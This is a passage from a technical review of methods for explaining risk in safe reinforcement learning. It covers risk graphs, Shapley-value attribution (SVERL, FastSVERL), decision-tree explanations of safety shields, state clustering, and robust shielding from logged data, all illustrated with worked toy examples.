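The number of rounds matters even more, and it explains the values of 0.39 and 0.09 in the earlier example of the isolated patient. Take a node that starts at 0 and always leads to a node with a constant risk R. Every round closes 1% of the remaining gap, so after 50 rounds the node has reached

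R × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 0.395R

A node two steps before the constant risk has to wait for the node between them to rise, and it reaches only

R × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹) ≈ 0.09R

Yet all patients in both nodes eventually have the same outcome. With 500 rounds, the two values would be 0.99R and 0.96R, and the curve before a death would be nearly flat. The steep rise over the last few hours therefore comes largely from stopping after 50 rounds.

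These distortions can rank patients' risk in the wrong order. In one node, one patient in 100 dies and the rest move on to nodes with no risk. Its value falls from 0.505 to 0.505 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.31. In another node, every patient dies eight hours later, but its value is 0.09, less than a third of the first node's.

Davoodi and Komeili plotted risk over time for several patients and published two of the curves, one for a patient who died and one for a patient who survived. They saw differences between the two outcomes and say that risk was evident before the death. But they "refrain from claiming success" because they had no robust way to prove the result valid. They also computed directions of risk, using linear regression instead of a classifier. They note that a proper evaluation would need real-world experiments, which health and ethical concerns may rule out.

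Their caution is right, but they could have tested part of the method fairly without experimenting on patients. They could have built the graph from some patients and calculated the risk for the others, as Fatemi and colleagues did when they held back 20% of their patients to test their warning flags. Davoodi and Komeili report no such split. If the patients in the curves also helped to build the graph, their own deaths raised the risk assigned to the nodes they passed through. A test on held-out patients would have shown whether the risk values predict death, but not whether the feature weights are correct.

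### Replications and later uses

Five years after Davoodi and Komeili presented the method at an IEEE conference in Melbourne, no one appears to have published a replication of these experiments, applied the method to a new problem or released public code. Surveys by Krajna and colleagues and by Saulières describe the method but don't test it. Krajna and colleagues give it a short paragraph and classify it as a local, post-hoc method for deterministic environments. That classification suits the graph, which doesn't separate the effects of chance from those of the agent's choices, but the hospital test was not deterministic.

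Later research on explaining safety has mostly used estimated probabilities. Shefin and colleagues get theirs from a risk critic, and Rieder and colleagues define the risk of a state as the lowest probability that any policy can achieve of a safety violation within h steps. Neither approach shows whether the weights in g are right.

The original experiments included no user study either, so it isn't known whether g helps anyone other than its designers predict or prevent a failure. Many papers on explaining reinforcement learning also lack one. Saulières counts only 55 user studies among 238 such papers.

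## Can Shapley values and other general attribution methods explain risk?

Unlike the slopes in the direction of risk g, Shapley values divide the risk estimate among the features. They work with any risk function, whether its values are a graph's marks or the output of a risk critic.

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed them as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players according to what each one adds. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit, even the party with 2 seats. To explain risk, the method treats the features as players and divides the risk estimate among them.

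### Dividing up the cart's risk

Let R(C) be the expected risk when someone knows only the features in the set C. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [R(C ∪ {i}) − R(C)]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in expected risk when feature i becomes known after those in C. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known.

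For the cart at (3, 1), we can use the eight states that the two-step graph search found, count each once, and give risky states a risk of 1 and the others 0.

| What is known | Matching states | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All eight | 0.375 |
| Distance is 3 | (3, 0), (3, 1) | 0 |
| Speed is 1 | (3, 1), (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 0.25 |
| Both | (3, 1) | 0 |

If the distance becomes known first, the expected risk drops from 0.375 to 0, and learning the speed changes nothing. If the speed becomes known first, the expected risk drops by 0.125 to 0.25, and learning the distance then lowers it to 0. Averaging the two orders gives distance −0.3125 and speed −0.0625. These shares add up to −0.375, the difference between this state's risk of 0 and the average risk of 0.375.

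Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole difference.
- Players who always add the same amount get equal shares.
- A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- The shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each game.

These conditions guarantee a consistent division of R. They don't guarantee that R is right.

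### Why the shares differ from the direction of risk

At the same state, g was (−0.25, +0.25), which weights distance and speed equally. The Shapley values give distance five times as much credit as speed, and speed has the opposite sign from the one it has in g. Both answers are correct. A speed of 1 is safer than the mixture of speeds among the eight states, so knowing it lowers the expected risk, but going faster than 1 would raise the risk.

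The fitted linear model, 0.5 − 0.25d + 0.25v, makes the relationship exact. If the average of the eight states stands in for any hidden feature, the Shapley value in a linear model is the feature's weight times its distance from that average. The average distance is 1.5 and the average speed is 1, so the shares at (3, 1) are

distance: −0.25 × (3 − 1.5) = −0.375

speed: +0.25 × (1 − 1) = 0

Speed gets a share of zero because it is average, even though braking is the only way to make this cart safer. The shares help explain why the current estimate is unusually high or low, but deciding what to change requires the slopes.

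Shapley values can also give the features nonzero weights at the dead end (1, 2), where the graph search gave both a weight of 0. The risk at (1, 2) is 0.625 above the average for the same eight states, and speed receives 0.5625 of that difference and distance 0.0625. These shares are nonzero only because the comparison includes safe states that the cart has already left behind. If we compared (1, 2) only with the states ahead of it, every risk would be 1 and every share would be 0.

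### Choosing the states to compare with

The choice of reference states matters more than it may appear. This table shows the shares at (3, 1) for three reasonable choices, again counting every state once.

| Reference states | Average risk | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight found in two steps | 0.375 | −0.313 | −0.063 |
| The same without the two falls | 0.167 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
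| All eleven states in the graph | 0.273 | −0.261 | −0.011 |

Depending on the row, distance matters five times as much as speed, the same amount, or 23 times as much, even though the cart and its risk are the same in every row. Beechey and colleagues leave out states in which the episode has ended, as in the second row, and weight the others by how often the explained policy visits them. A log gives the logging policy's frequencies instead. In a hospital, the shares would then compare a patient with the patients that hospital usually treats, so a reading that looks alarming on a general ward could get a small share in an intensive care unit.

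Beechey and colleagues also prove that when the reference states occur as often as they do under the policy, a feature's average share of a prediction over those states is always 0. Averaging the signed shares therefore can't identify the most important feature overall, because the positive and negative shares cancel.

### Filling in the features that nobody knows

Computing R(C) requires filling in values for the unknown features, which is commonly done in two ways. The calculation above took these values only from states that match the known features, so every combination really occurred. This is called *conditional* or *on-manifold* filling-in. The alternative, *marginal* or *off-manifold* filling-in, takes the values from any reference state and combines them with the known features, as if the two sets of features were independent.

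Independent filling-in can create states that never appear in the log. With the distance fixed at 3 and the speed drawn from the eight states, a quarter of the combinations are (3, 2), which the cart can't reach from (3, 1). A risk critic trained on a log of only those eight states might easily assign (3, 2) a risk of 1, because both of its examples at speed 2 were hopeless, although braking would save the cart. The expected risk at distance 3 then becomes 0.25 instead of 0, and the shares of distance and speed change from −0.3125 and −0.0625 to −0.1875 each. Speed now looks as important as distance because of a wrong guess about an unreachable state, even though the critic is right about every state in the log. LIME had a similar problem with the lava behind the wall.

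Filling in from matching states has a different drawback: it can give credit to a feature the critic doesn't use. Suppose the cart has a second distance sensor that always agrees with the first and that the critic ignores. Either sensor reveals the distance, so they share its credit and get −0.167 each. Speed's share also changes, from −0.0625 to −0.042, because speed is now less likely to be the first feature known. With independent filling-in, the ignored sensor would correctly get 0. Beechey and colleagues point out that this guarantee matters less for neural networks, which tend to use every available input a little. They prefer matching states because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret.

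However, matching on exact values fails with continuous measurements. If no two logged states share a value for any feature, the value of any one feature identifies the state. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and each is equally likely to come first, so all the shares are equal. In a record with 47 such features, each would receive 1/47 of the difference, whatever the critic had learned. Matching therefore requires a model of which patients are similar enough to count as matches, and errors in that model affect the shares.

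### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

The Shapley values discussed so far divide a risk estimate among features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced a framework, SVERL, to clarify what a Shapley value explains when an agent also uses the features to choose actions. The 2025 version of SVERL separates three quantities that features can influence.

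- *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent chooses a given action. When some features are hidden, the framework averages the policy's action probabilities over the matching states.
- *Outcome* is the return the agent actually gets. When features are hidden, the agent uses those averaged probabilities every time it visits the state being explained and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
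- *Prediction* is someone's estimate of the return. Hiding features makes the estimate less informed, but the agent still acts with full knowledge.

The example of a cart that has to move up one step and park shows how these differ for risk. The cart accelerates from (3, 0) to (2, 1), then brakes to a stop at (2, 0), where the episode ends. It spends half its moves in each of the first two states, and either feature alone distinguishes them. If both features were hidden, it would accelerate half the time and brake half the time. Replacing return with the chance of a fall gives these shares.

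| State | Behaviour (each feature) | Outcome (each feature) | Prediction (each feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), accelerates | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1), brakes | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

At (3, 0), the features affect the choice but not the risk, because a cart that brakes by mistake stays where it is and tries again. At (2, 1), a cart that accelerates by mistake falls. An agent that couldn't read either feature would fall half the time there, so each feature is credited with lowering the probability of a fall by 0.25. The prediction shares are 0 in both states because the actual agent never falls, so knowing its state doesn't change the forecast.

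Beechey and colleagues make the same point with a noughts-and-crosses position in which the agent must block its opponent or lose. The opponent's two marks have the largest outcome shares, but all the prediction shares are 0 because an agent that plays perfectly draws from every position.

None of the three kinds of share helps explain the risk of the policy that always accelerates. Its behaviour and outcome shares are 0 because its action doesn't depend on the features, and its prediction shares are 0 because its risk is the same in every state. Readers therefore need to look at the risk itself as well as the shares.

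### Were earlier uses wrong?

Beechey and colleagues claimed in 2023 that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were "incorrect or incomplete". Most of this work ran SHAP, a popular Python package for estimating Shapley values, on an agent's policy or value function, in applications such as traffic signals, drones and power grids. They objected that the package treats features as independent, and that a value function doesn't show what would happen if the agent lost access to a feature, because it always evaluates the original policy.

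One of their examples is a small grid with four states, where the best action is always north. Going north has a predicted return of 8, 8, 9 and 9 in the four states. The vertical position gets a Shapley value of −0.5 in the first state, because knowing it lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. But an agent that didn't know its position would still go north and get the same return, so the position contributes nothing to its performance.

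SHAP values for a policy are arguably incomplete because they explain why the policy chose an action but not whether the choice mattered. Some applications to discrete actions also mistakenly average the action numbers. The average of actions 1 and 3 is 2, which may be an unrelated action or not an action at all, so one has to average the action probabilities instead.

The 2025 paper is less critical of applying SHAP to a value function. It treats this as a version of the prediction explanation with independent filling-in, which is legitimate as long as nobody takes it for an explanation of behaviour or performance. That seems the better judgement, particularly for risk, because a nurse watching a monitor wants to know which readings worsen a patient's predicted outlook. Asking what would happen if the treating doctor couldn't see the blood pressure is a separate question, and the answer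 is mainly useful for deciding which sensors to trust or buy.

### Putting a safety cost in place of return

SVERL explains expected return. The parking example extends it to divide up a safety cost instead. Beechey and colleagues don't propose this extension, but the proofs hold for costs as well as rewards. When a cost is divided, a positive share means that the feature raises the risk.

One of Beechey and colleagues' experiments nearly does this. In their version of Minesweeper, the agent gets −1 for opening a mine, which ends the game, and 0 for everything else. As in Dead-end Discovery, the undiscounted expected return therefore equals the negative of the probability of failure. The board has 16 squares and two mines, which gives about 175,000 states and is close to the limit for exact calculation. They examined two successive positions. In both, the clue that located the second mine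 by itself had the largest behaviour and outcome shares. For predictions, opened squares had positive shares and unopened squares had negative ones, so every unopened square raised the estimated chance of hitting a mine.

Estimating cost separately from reward prevents a feature's effects on the two from cancelling out in the attribution. Suppose a critic estimates reward minus cost, and the cart's speed adds 0.2 to the expected reward and 0.2 to the expected cost. Because Shapley values are additive, speed's attribution is exactly 0 for this critic, but it would be 0.2 for a critic that estimates cost alone.

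Prediction is also the easiest of the three to explain from a log alone, because it requires only a risk critic and a set of states. Explaining behaviour requires the policy's action probabilities, which we would have to estimate if the logged decisions came from a team of doctors. Explaining outcomes requires knowing what happens after an agent makes mistakes because features are hidden from it, and the parking cart's log contains no such mistakes.

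Whichever quantity someone explains, the shares are statistical and can be misread. In one Minesweeper position, unopened squares with mines under them had negative outcome shares, which suggested that seeing these squares makes the agent more likely to open them. Beechey and colleagues had to compute a further set of Shapley values to confirm this, and they stress that it could have turned out otherwise. They also correct their own earlier interpretation of a taxi-driving example, in which they had swapped two coordinates and used only some of the feature combinations. A doctor interpreting shares for 44 variables will need help, since even the method's designers made these mistakes.

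To support using prediction shares as advice, they describe a dice game in which the agent may re-roll either of two dice and wins if the total is at least 10. In every state, a die has a negative share exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. But each die can change without affecting the other, which isn't true of the cart's distance and speed or of most measurements of a patient.

### How FastSVERL learns the shares

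The formula uses R(C) for each of the 2ⁿ sets of features. The 44 variables in the sepsis records give about 18 trillion sets, each requiring an average over the matching states. FastSVERL, a method from *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), replaces both the sum over sets and the averages over states with neural networks. For a prediction of risk, it would work as follows.

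1. Take a state from the data, hide a random set of its features behind a placeholder value, and train a network to predict the critic's full estimate from what is left. Several states can look the same once features are hidden, so the network can't predict each one exactly. The squared error is smallest when it predicts their average, which is R(C).
2. Train another network that takes a complete state and outputs one share per feature. For a random set C, the shares of its features should add up to R(C) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the average risk with nothing known. The training penalises the squared difference and samples very small and very large sets most often.
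3. Add up all the shares, compare the total with the known difference between the state's risk and the average, and spread any discrepancy equally over the features.

We can check the last two steps by hand for the cart at (3, 1). With two features, the only sets to sample are distance alone and speed alone. The best-fitting shares are therefore −0.375 for distance and −0.125 for speed, which sum to −0.5. They should sum to −0.375, so we add 0.0625 to each. This gives −0.3125 and −0.0625, the exact Shapley values.

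Once trained, the second network gives the shares for any state in one pass. Beechey and Şimşek prove that these shares are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution, which can't be taken for granted in practice. To explain outcomes, they add a network that estimates the agent's return when features are hidden from it, but they offer no such proof for this network.

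Most of their tests used Mastermind, the code-breaking game. In the smallest version, the code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has two guesses. This version has only 53 states, each with eight features, so they could compare the networks with exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three networks used to explain outcomes, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.1. An error of 0.1 is larger than the cart's entire share for speed, though it would be fairly small for many purposes.

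The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The networks for behaviour converged after roughly 1.2 million and 0.7 million updates, about the same as with 24 features. Exact values could not be computed at this scale, so this shows that the training is feasible but not that the shares are right. If the second network matched the first perfectly, it would also reproduce all its mistakes.

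Beechey and Şimşek also tried leaving out the first network. They used the value of a single stored state, drawn from those with the same visible features, as a noisy substitute for the network's estimate of R(C). In the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact values. The method needs stored states with matching features, which are easy to find with 53 states but may be impossible to find with continuous readings.

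### Can importance weights correct for another policy's data?

Both networks should train on states in the proportions in which the explained policy visits them. If the data come from other policies, the proportions are wrong. The proper correction is to multiply each state's training error by

p^π(s) / p^B(s)

where p^π(s) is how often the explained policy visits the state and p^B(s) is how often the state appears in the data. Neither is usually known, so Beechey and Şimşek substitute a ratio of action probabilities,

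w = π(a | s) / π_t(a | s)

where a is the recorded action and π_t is the policy that chose it. They tested this in the smallest Mastermind game, using the record of the agent's own training to explain its final policy. They compared three ways to train the network that handles hidden features: fresh data from the final policy, the training record with weights, and the same record without them. Fresh data gave the lowest error and the unweighted record the highest, both for behaviour and for predictions. Beechey and Şimşek present the errors as curves and don't state their values, so it is hard to say how much the weights are worth.

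In a small grid world, errors were larger with the weights than without them until the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to 1 in each training batch. Clipping extreme weights, a common remedy for noise, also reduced accuracy.

This substitution appears to have a deeper problem. With the random logging policy and an explained policy that always accelerates, a logged acceleration gets a weight of 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3 in every state, and braking or holding gets 0. Each action occurs a third of the time, so the average weight in every state is 1. Because the training error depends only on the state, the weights leave the mixture of states unchanged on average. A cart that starts at (3, 1) and always accelerates never visits (3, 0), but (3, 0) keeps its full influence.

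The same calculation works whenever the logging policy has some chance of taking each action the explained policy would take. If it never takes some of those actions, the average weight falls below 1 and the affected states count for less. That isn't the right correction either, since the explained policy may visit those states often. The improvement in Mastermind must therefore have another cause, perhaps the finite amount of data or the rescaling, and there is little reason to expect a similar improvement with a different log.

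The weights also require the logging policy's action probabilities, which a program can save during training but hospitals don't record. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that the method depends on the data covering the states the explained policy visits, and that the weights become erratic when the policies differ greatly. They call continuous states a major challenge because stored experience covers them only sparsely, and they haven't tested whether the explanations help people. FastSVERL makes Shapley values practical to compute, but explaining an agent from its own training record, which is full of data from near-copies of that agent, is much easier than explaining it from a log of someone else's decisions.

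### Gradients, and SHAP inside a critic

Computing the gradient of a risk critic doesn't involve sets of features. Beechey and colleagues criticise gradient-based methods for lacking the guarantees of Shapley values, and note that some of them give different attributions for two models with identical outputs. An ordinary gradient doesn't have the second problem, because two functions that are equal everywhere have equal gradients.

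Integrated gradients (Sundararajan et al., 2017) adds up the slopes of the risk function along a straight line from a reference state to the current one, so that the features' shares sum to the difference in risk between the two states. For the cart's linear model, with the average state as the reference, it gives shares of −0.375 and 0, the same as the Shapley calculation. For a curved risk function, the line may pass through states that no log contains, which is the same problem that arises when features are filled in independently.

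*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values during training. The method computes them from a critic and gives more influential features more weight in the policy's updates. The critic belongs to a class of functions for which the averages over hidden features have a closed form, so the method doesn't need to sample sets of features. The paper reports better returns on three simulated control tasks, with a modest increase in running time.

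Better returns show that the shares helped training, but shares can help training without being accurate explanations. The critic also estimates reward, not risk, and the method needs fresh experience from the current policy, so it can't run on a fixed log. Anyone applying its formula to a risk critic would need to check how it fills in hidden features, because the paper's abstract and equations use "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" in opposite senses.

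## Can risk be explained by rules or groups of states instead of weights?

Slopes and Shapley values both give each feature a number. A driving instructor is more likely to give a rule, such as "you are too fast for a gap of five metres". Rieder and colleagues produce rules like this in the form of decision trees. Shefin and colleagues sort recorded states into clusters and give each cluster a risk.

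### Three trees for one refused action

Rieder and colleagues explain a *shield*, a program that blocks an agent's riskier actions. A shield is usually a lookup table that lists the allowed actions in each state but not why the others are blocked.

Their method starts from a complete model of the environment with a finite number of states. A state's risk, as before, is the lowest achievable probability of breaking a safety rule within h steps. The risk of an action is the average over the states it may lead to:

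risk(s, a, h) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

An action is safe if its risk is at most a user-chosen threshold ε. The threshold determines the four classes of state described earlier: safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. In a critical state the shield allows only the safe actions, and in a dangerous state it allows only the least risky action.

The explanation has three levels. In the earlier example, the user asks why a vehicle four metres from an obstacle may not keep its speed.

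- **Level 1** is a decision tree that sorts all states into the four classes. The state is critical because the gap is between 3 and 10 metres.
- **Level 2** is a smaller tree for the states in that branch, and it gives the allowed actions. Below 5 metres, only braking is allowed. With a larger gap, the vehicle could also keep its speed.
- **Level 3** is a tree of possible futures that start with the refused action and continue with the safest ones. Here it shows the collision that follows if the vehicle keeps its speed, even if it brakes afterwards.

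When chance is involved, Level 3 collects the most probable failing runs until their total probability exceeds ε. In one test, an agent crossed a slippery frozen lake with ε set to 0.075. For a refused move north, the collected runs had a total probability of 0.08. This is enough to justify the refusal, but the true risk may be higher because the search stops once the total exceeds ε.

For the original cart, with ε = 0 and a long horizon, the Level 1 tree is short:

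- At d = 0, the state is unsafe.
- At d = 1, it is dangerous if v = 2 and critical otherwise.
- At d = 2 or 3, it is safe if v = 0 and critical otherwise.

The cart at (3, 1) is therefore critical. The Level 2 tree for its branch has a single test, which is on speed. At speed 2 the cart must brake, and at speed 1 it may brake or hold. Level 3 shows that accelerating leads to the dead end (1, 2). The direction of risk at (3, 1) also pointed to lower speed and greater distance as safer, but it didn't show where the danger begins.

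These trees explain the shield rather than the agent's policy. They use the best-action risk, so (3, 0) counts as safe even for the policy that always accelerates. An active shield would block that policy's second acceleration, but without one the label "safe" would be misleading.

Small permitted risks can also add up. Suppose one action fails 4% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, while another carries no risk. With ε = 0.05, the shield allows the risky action every time, and after 50 uses the chance of failure is 87%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that an agent under such a shield may still reach a state where the guarantee fails. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proposes shields that guarantee a limit on overall risk, but they require full knowledge of the model.

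### How large the trees become

Rieder and colleagues measure how easy a tree is to understand by counting its nodes. This table compares their trees with the original shields for a car on a highway and for two versions of a taxiing aircraft.

| Scenario | Shield table | Single tree | Level 1 | Level 2 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
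| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a single tree. In the largest scenario, that tree is about 400 times smaller than the table. Splitting it into levels leaves about 102 nodes to read instead of 555. In three of the six scenarios, however, the Level 1 tree and an average Level 2 tree together are slightly larger than the single tree. Individual Level 2 trees can also be larger than average, such as one with 81 nodes in the scenario with two lanes and variable speed.

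The trees get larger when dangers interact. On random frozen lake maps, the trees stayed small even on large maps when about 4% of the squares were holes, but grew when 20% were, because a square surrounded by several holes is harder to classify.

The size of the trees also depends on the tests that people supply. For the highway, Rieder and colleagues added tests of quantities such as the gap that would remain if the car braked. They report that another test of this kind would drastically shrink the largest trees but would require more detailed knowledge of the problem.

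The cart's Level 1 tree has nine nodes, which is the minimum if every test uses only distance (d) or only speed (v). Allowing tests on d − 2v reduces it to seven. After a test for d = 0, the state is safe if d − 2v is at least 2, critical from −2 to 1, and dangerous below that. But few people would find a tree that uses "distance minus twice the speed" easier to understand than the larger one, so node count is an imperfect measure of clarity. Rieder and colleagues leave a user study of their trees to future work.

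### Clusters of recorded states

Shefin and colleagues' method, xSRL, extends CAPS, which McCalmon and colleagues published in 2022. xSRL starts with recorded episodes of the agent being explained and needs no model of the environment.

1. An algorithm called CLTree sorts the recorded states into a hierarchy of clusters. A search then picks a set of clusters that predicts the agent's transitions well and is still readable.
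2. Each cluster becomes a node in a graph. The edges show the agent's actions and the probabilities of moving to other clusters. Saulières notes that CAPS also highlights the most important clusters and describes each in a sentence, which it builds from conditions that the user supplies.
3. xSRL trains a critic for future task reward as well as a risk critic, and shows both critics' averages over each cluster on its node.

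Some agents have a separate safety policy that can override the task policy. For these agents, xSRL also labels each edge with the policy that made most of the decisions there. A user can then see whether the agent was pursuing its goal or avoiding danger.

The printed formula for training the risk critic has an error. It gives the loss as

½ (Q(s, a) − E[Q(s′, a′)])²

which contains neither the immediate cost nor the discount factor. A critic that returned 0 for every state and action would have a loss of exactly 0, so training could never teach it where failures happen. This is probably a misprint, since the definition of risk just before it includes both. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give the standard form:

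½ (Q(s, a) − [c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]])²

Here c is 1 if the state s violates the safety limit and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − c) removes all costs after a violation, which ends the episode. The risk critic described earlier works the same way, except that it counts the cost one step sooner, on the move into the fatal state.

### What an average hides

Suppose one cluster holds the cart's three states at speed 2, each recorded once, and the policy always brakes. The cart always falls from (1, 2) and never falls from (2, 2) or (3, 2). The cluster's average risk is 1/3, which is wrong for all three states. If (3, 2) were recorded 18 times and the other two states once each, the average would be 0.05.

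The edges have a similar problem. One of the three states leads to a fall, so the graph shows a one-in-three chance that braking ends in a fall. A reader might conclude that the brakes are unreliable, although this cart's brakes never fail. Topin and Veloso also average the transition probabilities within a group and acknowledge that its states may differ.

The loss can be large. In Shefin and colleagues' tests, the graph's risk estimates had a normalised error of 33% to 63%, depending on the agent. Still, participants in their user study answered most questions about the safer agents correctly. Showing the highest and lowest risk in each cluster beside the average would be an easy improvement.

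Written descriptions of clusters can also leave out dangerous states. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) turns clusters into rules by keeping the most frequent kinds of state until they cover a chosen share of the cluster, then listing the conditions they all meet. Suppose 95% of a cluster's states are "fast and far from the edge" and 5% are "fast and near the edge". If the chosen share is 90%, the description becomes "fast and far from the edge", which leaves out the dangerous 5%.

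One remedy is to group states by where the policy leads. If the policy gets from s to s′ along some path with probability P, the two states' probabilities of eventual failure can differ by at most 1 − P, or 0.05 if P is 0.95. This is because a run from s either follows that path, and then has the risk of s′, or does something else, with probability 1 − P. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* groups states partly by such paths. In a grid of four rooms, its groups roughly matched the rooms, whereas grouping states by the agent's action scattered each group across the map. The paper used its groups to find the agent's intermediate goals, so whether they would also suit risk is untested.

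### How rules and clusters compare with weights

The rule "too fast within five metres" combines two conditions, so the effect of speed depends on the distance. For example, there could be four equally common situations, near or far and slow or fast, where "near and fast" has a risk of 1 and the others have a risk of 0. A least-squares fit gives "near" and "fast" a weight of 0.5 each. The fitted risk is correctly highest for "near and fast", at 0.75, but the weight on speed adds 0.5 to the risk even far from the obstacle. Separate local fits could give speed different weights near the obstacle and far from it, but none of them would show that the change comes at five metres.

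Trees can also represent danger on two sides. A linear fit from the middle of the platform gave the cart's position a weight of 0, even though the cart can fall off either end. A tree can describe that danger exactly with two threshold tests. For the taxiing aircraft, Rieder and colleagues use a single test on the absolute value of its deviation from the centreline.

Weights have an advantage when a boundary runs diagonally. Suppose distance and speed each take 100 values, and a state is dangerous when its speed is at least as large as its distance. A linear model needs one inequality. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs at least 100 leaves, because no two states where speed equals distance can share a leaf. Weights also show how quickly risk changes, whereas a tree assigns the same risk to a car just inside a threshold and one far inside it.

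| | Direction of risk | Decision trees | Clusters in xSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A rate of change for each feature | Thresholds and allowed actions | Average risk of each group |
| Main loss | Where the danger begins | Differences of degree within a class | Differences between states in a group |
| Future actions | Any logged moves | The safest ones | Those of the explained policy |
| Required data | Logged transitions and a definition of failure | A complete, discrete model with probabilities | Recorded episodes of the explained policy |

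The available data may determine which method to use. xSRL can't use a log of decisions made by anyone other than the agent being explained, and even a log from the right agent may contain no failures if it is short. CAPS uses up to 500 steps. If an agent fails once in 1,000 steps on average, there is about a 61% chance that 500 steps include no failure, and the graph would then have no node for one.

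### Estimating the model from a log

The decision trees require a model, which someone with a log could estimate by counting transitions. The trees would still match the shield exactly, but the shield's guarantee would hold only for the estimated model. Even a carefully built model can be slightly wrong. Rieder and colleagues saw a few crashes while training a shielded agent on the three-lane highway with variable speed, even though the threshold allowed no risk, and they attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in the model.

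A small log can produce much larger errors. If the cart's brakes fail one time in five and the log holds only ten attempts to brake, there is an 11% chance that all ten succeeded. The brakes would then never fail in the estimated model, and Level 2 would allow braking at (2, 2) as a safe action, although its true risk is 36%. Level 3 would not reveal the risk either, because the model contains no run in which the brakes fail. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found that shields built on simple estimates like these often missed the required level of safety when samples were small to moderate.

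A safer approach is to estimate a range for each probability and assume the worst value in it. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed log in this way. The margin on either side of an estimated probability is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

where N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong.

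Suppose the log has 100 attempts to brake at (2, 1) and another 100 at (1, 1), with 20 failures in each. With δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.16, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.36. The simple estimate of the risk of braking at (2, 1) is again 0.04, the probability of two failures in a row, and the worst case is 0.13. With a threshold of 0.05, the state is critical under the simple estimate but dangerous in the worst case. Bringing the worst case below the threshold would take about 4,750 attempts in each state, if the observed failure rate stayed at 20%.

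Galesloot and colleagues can then guarantee, with a chosen probability (90% in their experiments), that every action the shield allows is within the risk threshold in the real environment. The guarantee assumes that an action within the threshold always exists. It also requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, including, for the cart, that the brakes can fail. A log can't supply this knowledge because, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, no number of observations can prove that a transition never happens. They avoid this problem by assuming a minimum probability for every possible transition.

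Caution harms explanations as well as performance. An action that nobody tried has a very wide probability range, so a worst-case shield will usually block it. The Level 2 tree would then treat it the same as an action that the log shows to be deadly. Level 3 would also be misleading, because it would show failing runs with worst-case probabilities that may be far above the real ones.

Building the trees twice, once for each of two shields, should separate the two cases. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* describes an optimistic shield, which assumes the best values in each range, and a pessimistic one. If both block an action, the log supports calling it dangerous. If only the pessimistic shield blocks it, the explanation should be that there is too little data. For example, after 100 attempts, the risk of braking at (2, 1) could still be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.13.

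## How do gaps and hidden causes in the log mislead an explanation?

The transition graph can unintentionally treat an untried action as dangerous, which a worst-case shield does by design. Removing one move from the cart's log is enough to change which feature looks most important.

### One missing move

Suppose nobody in the log ever braked at (1, 1), so the log is missing one of the 27 moves, the one from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The only recorded exits from (1, 1) are then falls, so the algorithm wrongly marks it as a dead end. It also wrongly marks (2, 2) as a dead end, because the only safe exit from (2, 2) leads to (1, 1).

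By Davoodi and Komeili's softened definition these marks are correct, because no *known* policy avoids a fall from either state. The explanation still changes. From (3, 1), a two-step search finds the same eight nodes as with the full log, but four of them are now risky instead of three. The least-squares conditions become

10a − 4b = −4

−4a + 4b = 2

which give g = (−0.33, +0.17) instead of (−0.25, +0.25). Distance now appears twice as important as speed, although the cart and its brakes are the same as before.

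Nothing in the fit reveals the error. The fitted risk is at least 0.67 for every node marked risky and at most 0.33 for every other node, so comparing fitted values with labels, which exposed the problem for the cart with two edges, finds no mismatch here. Counting the actions behind each mark does help. At (1, 1) the count for braking is zero, so the mark means only that nobody tried to stop. The graph discards actions, so this count must come from the log, which is possible only if the log recorded actions.

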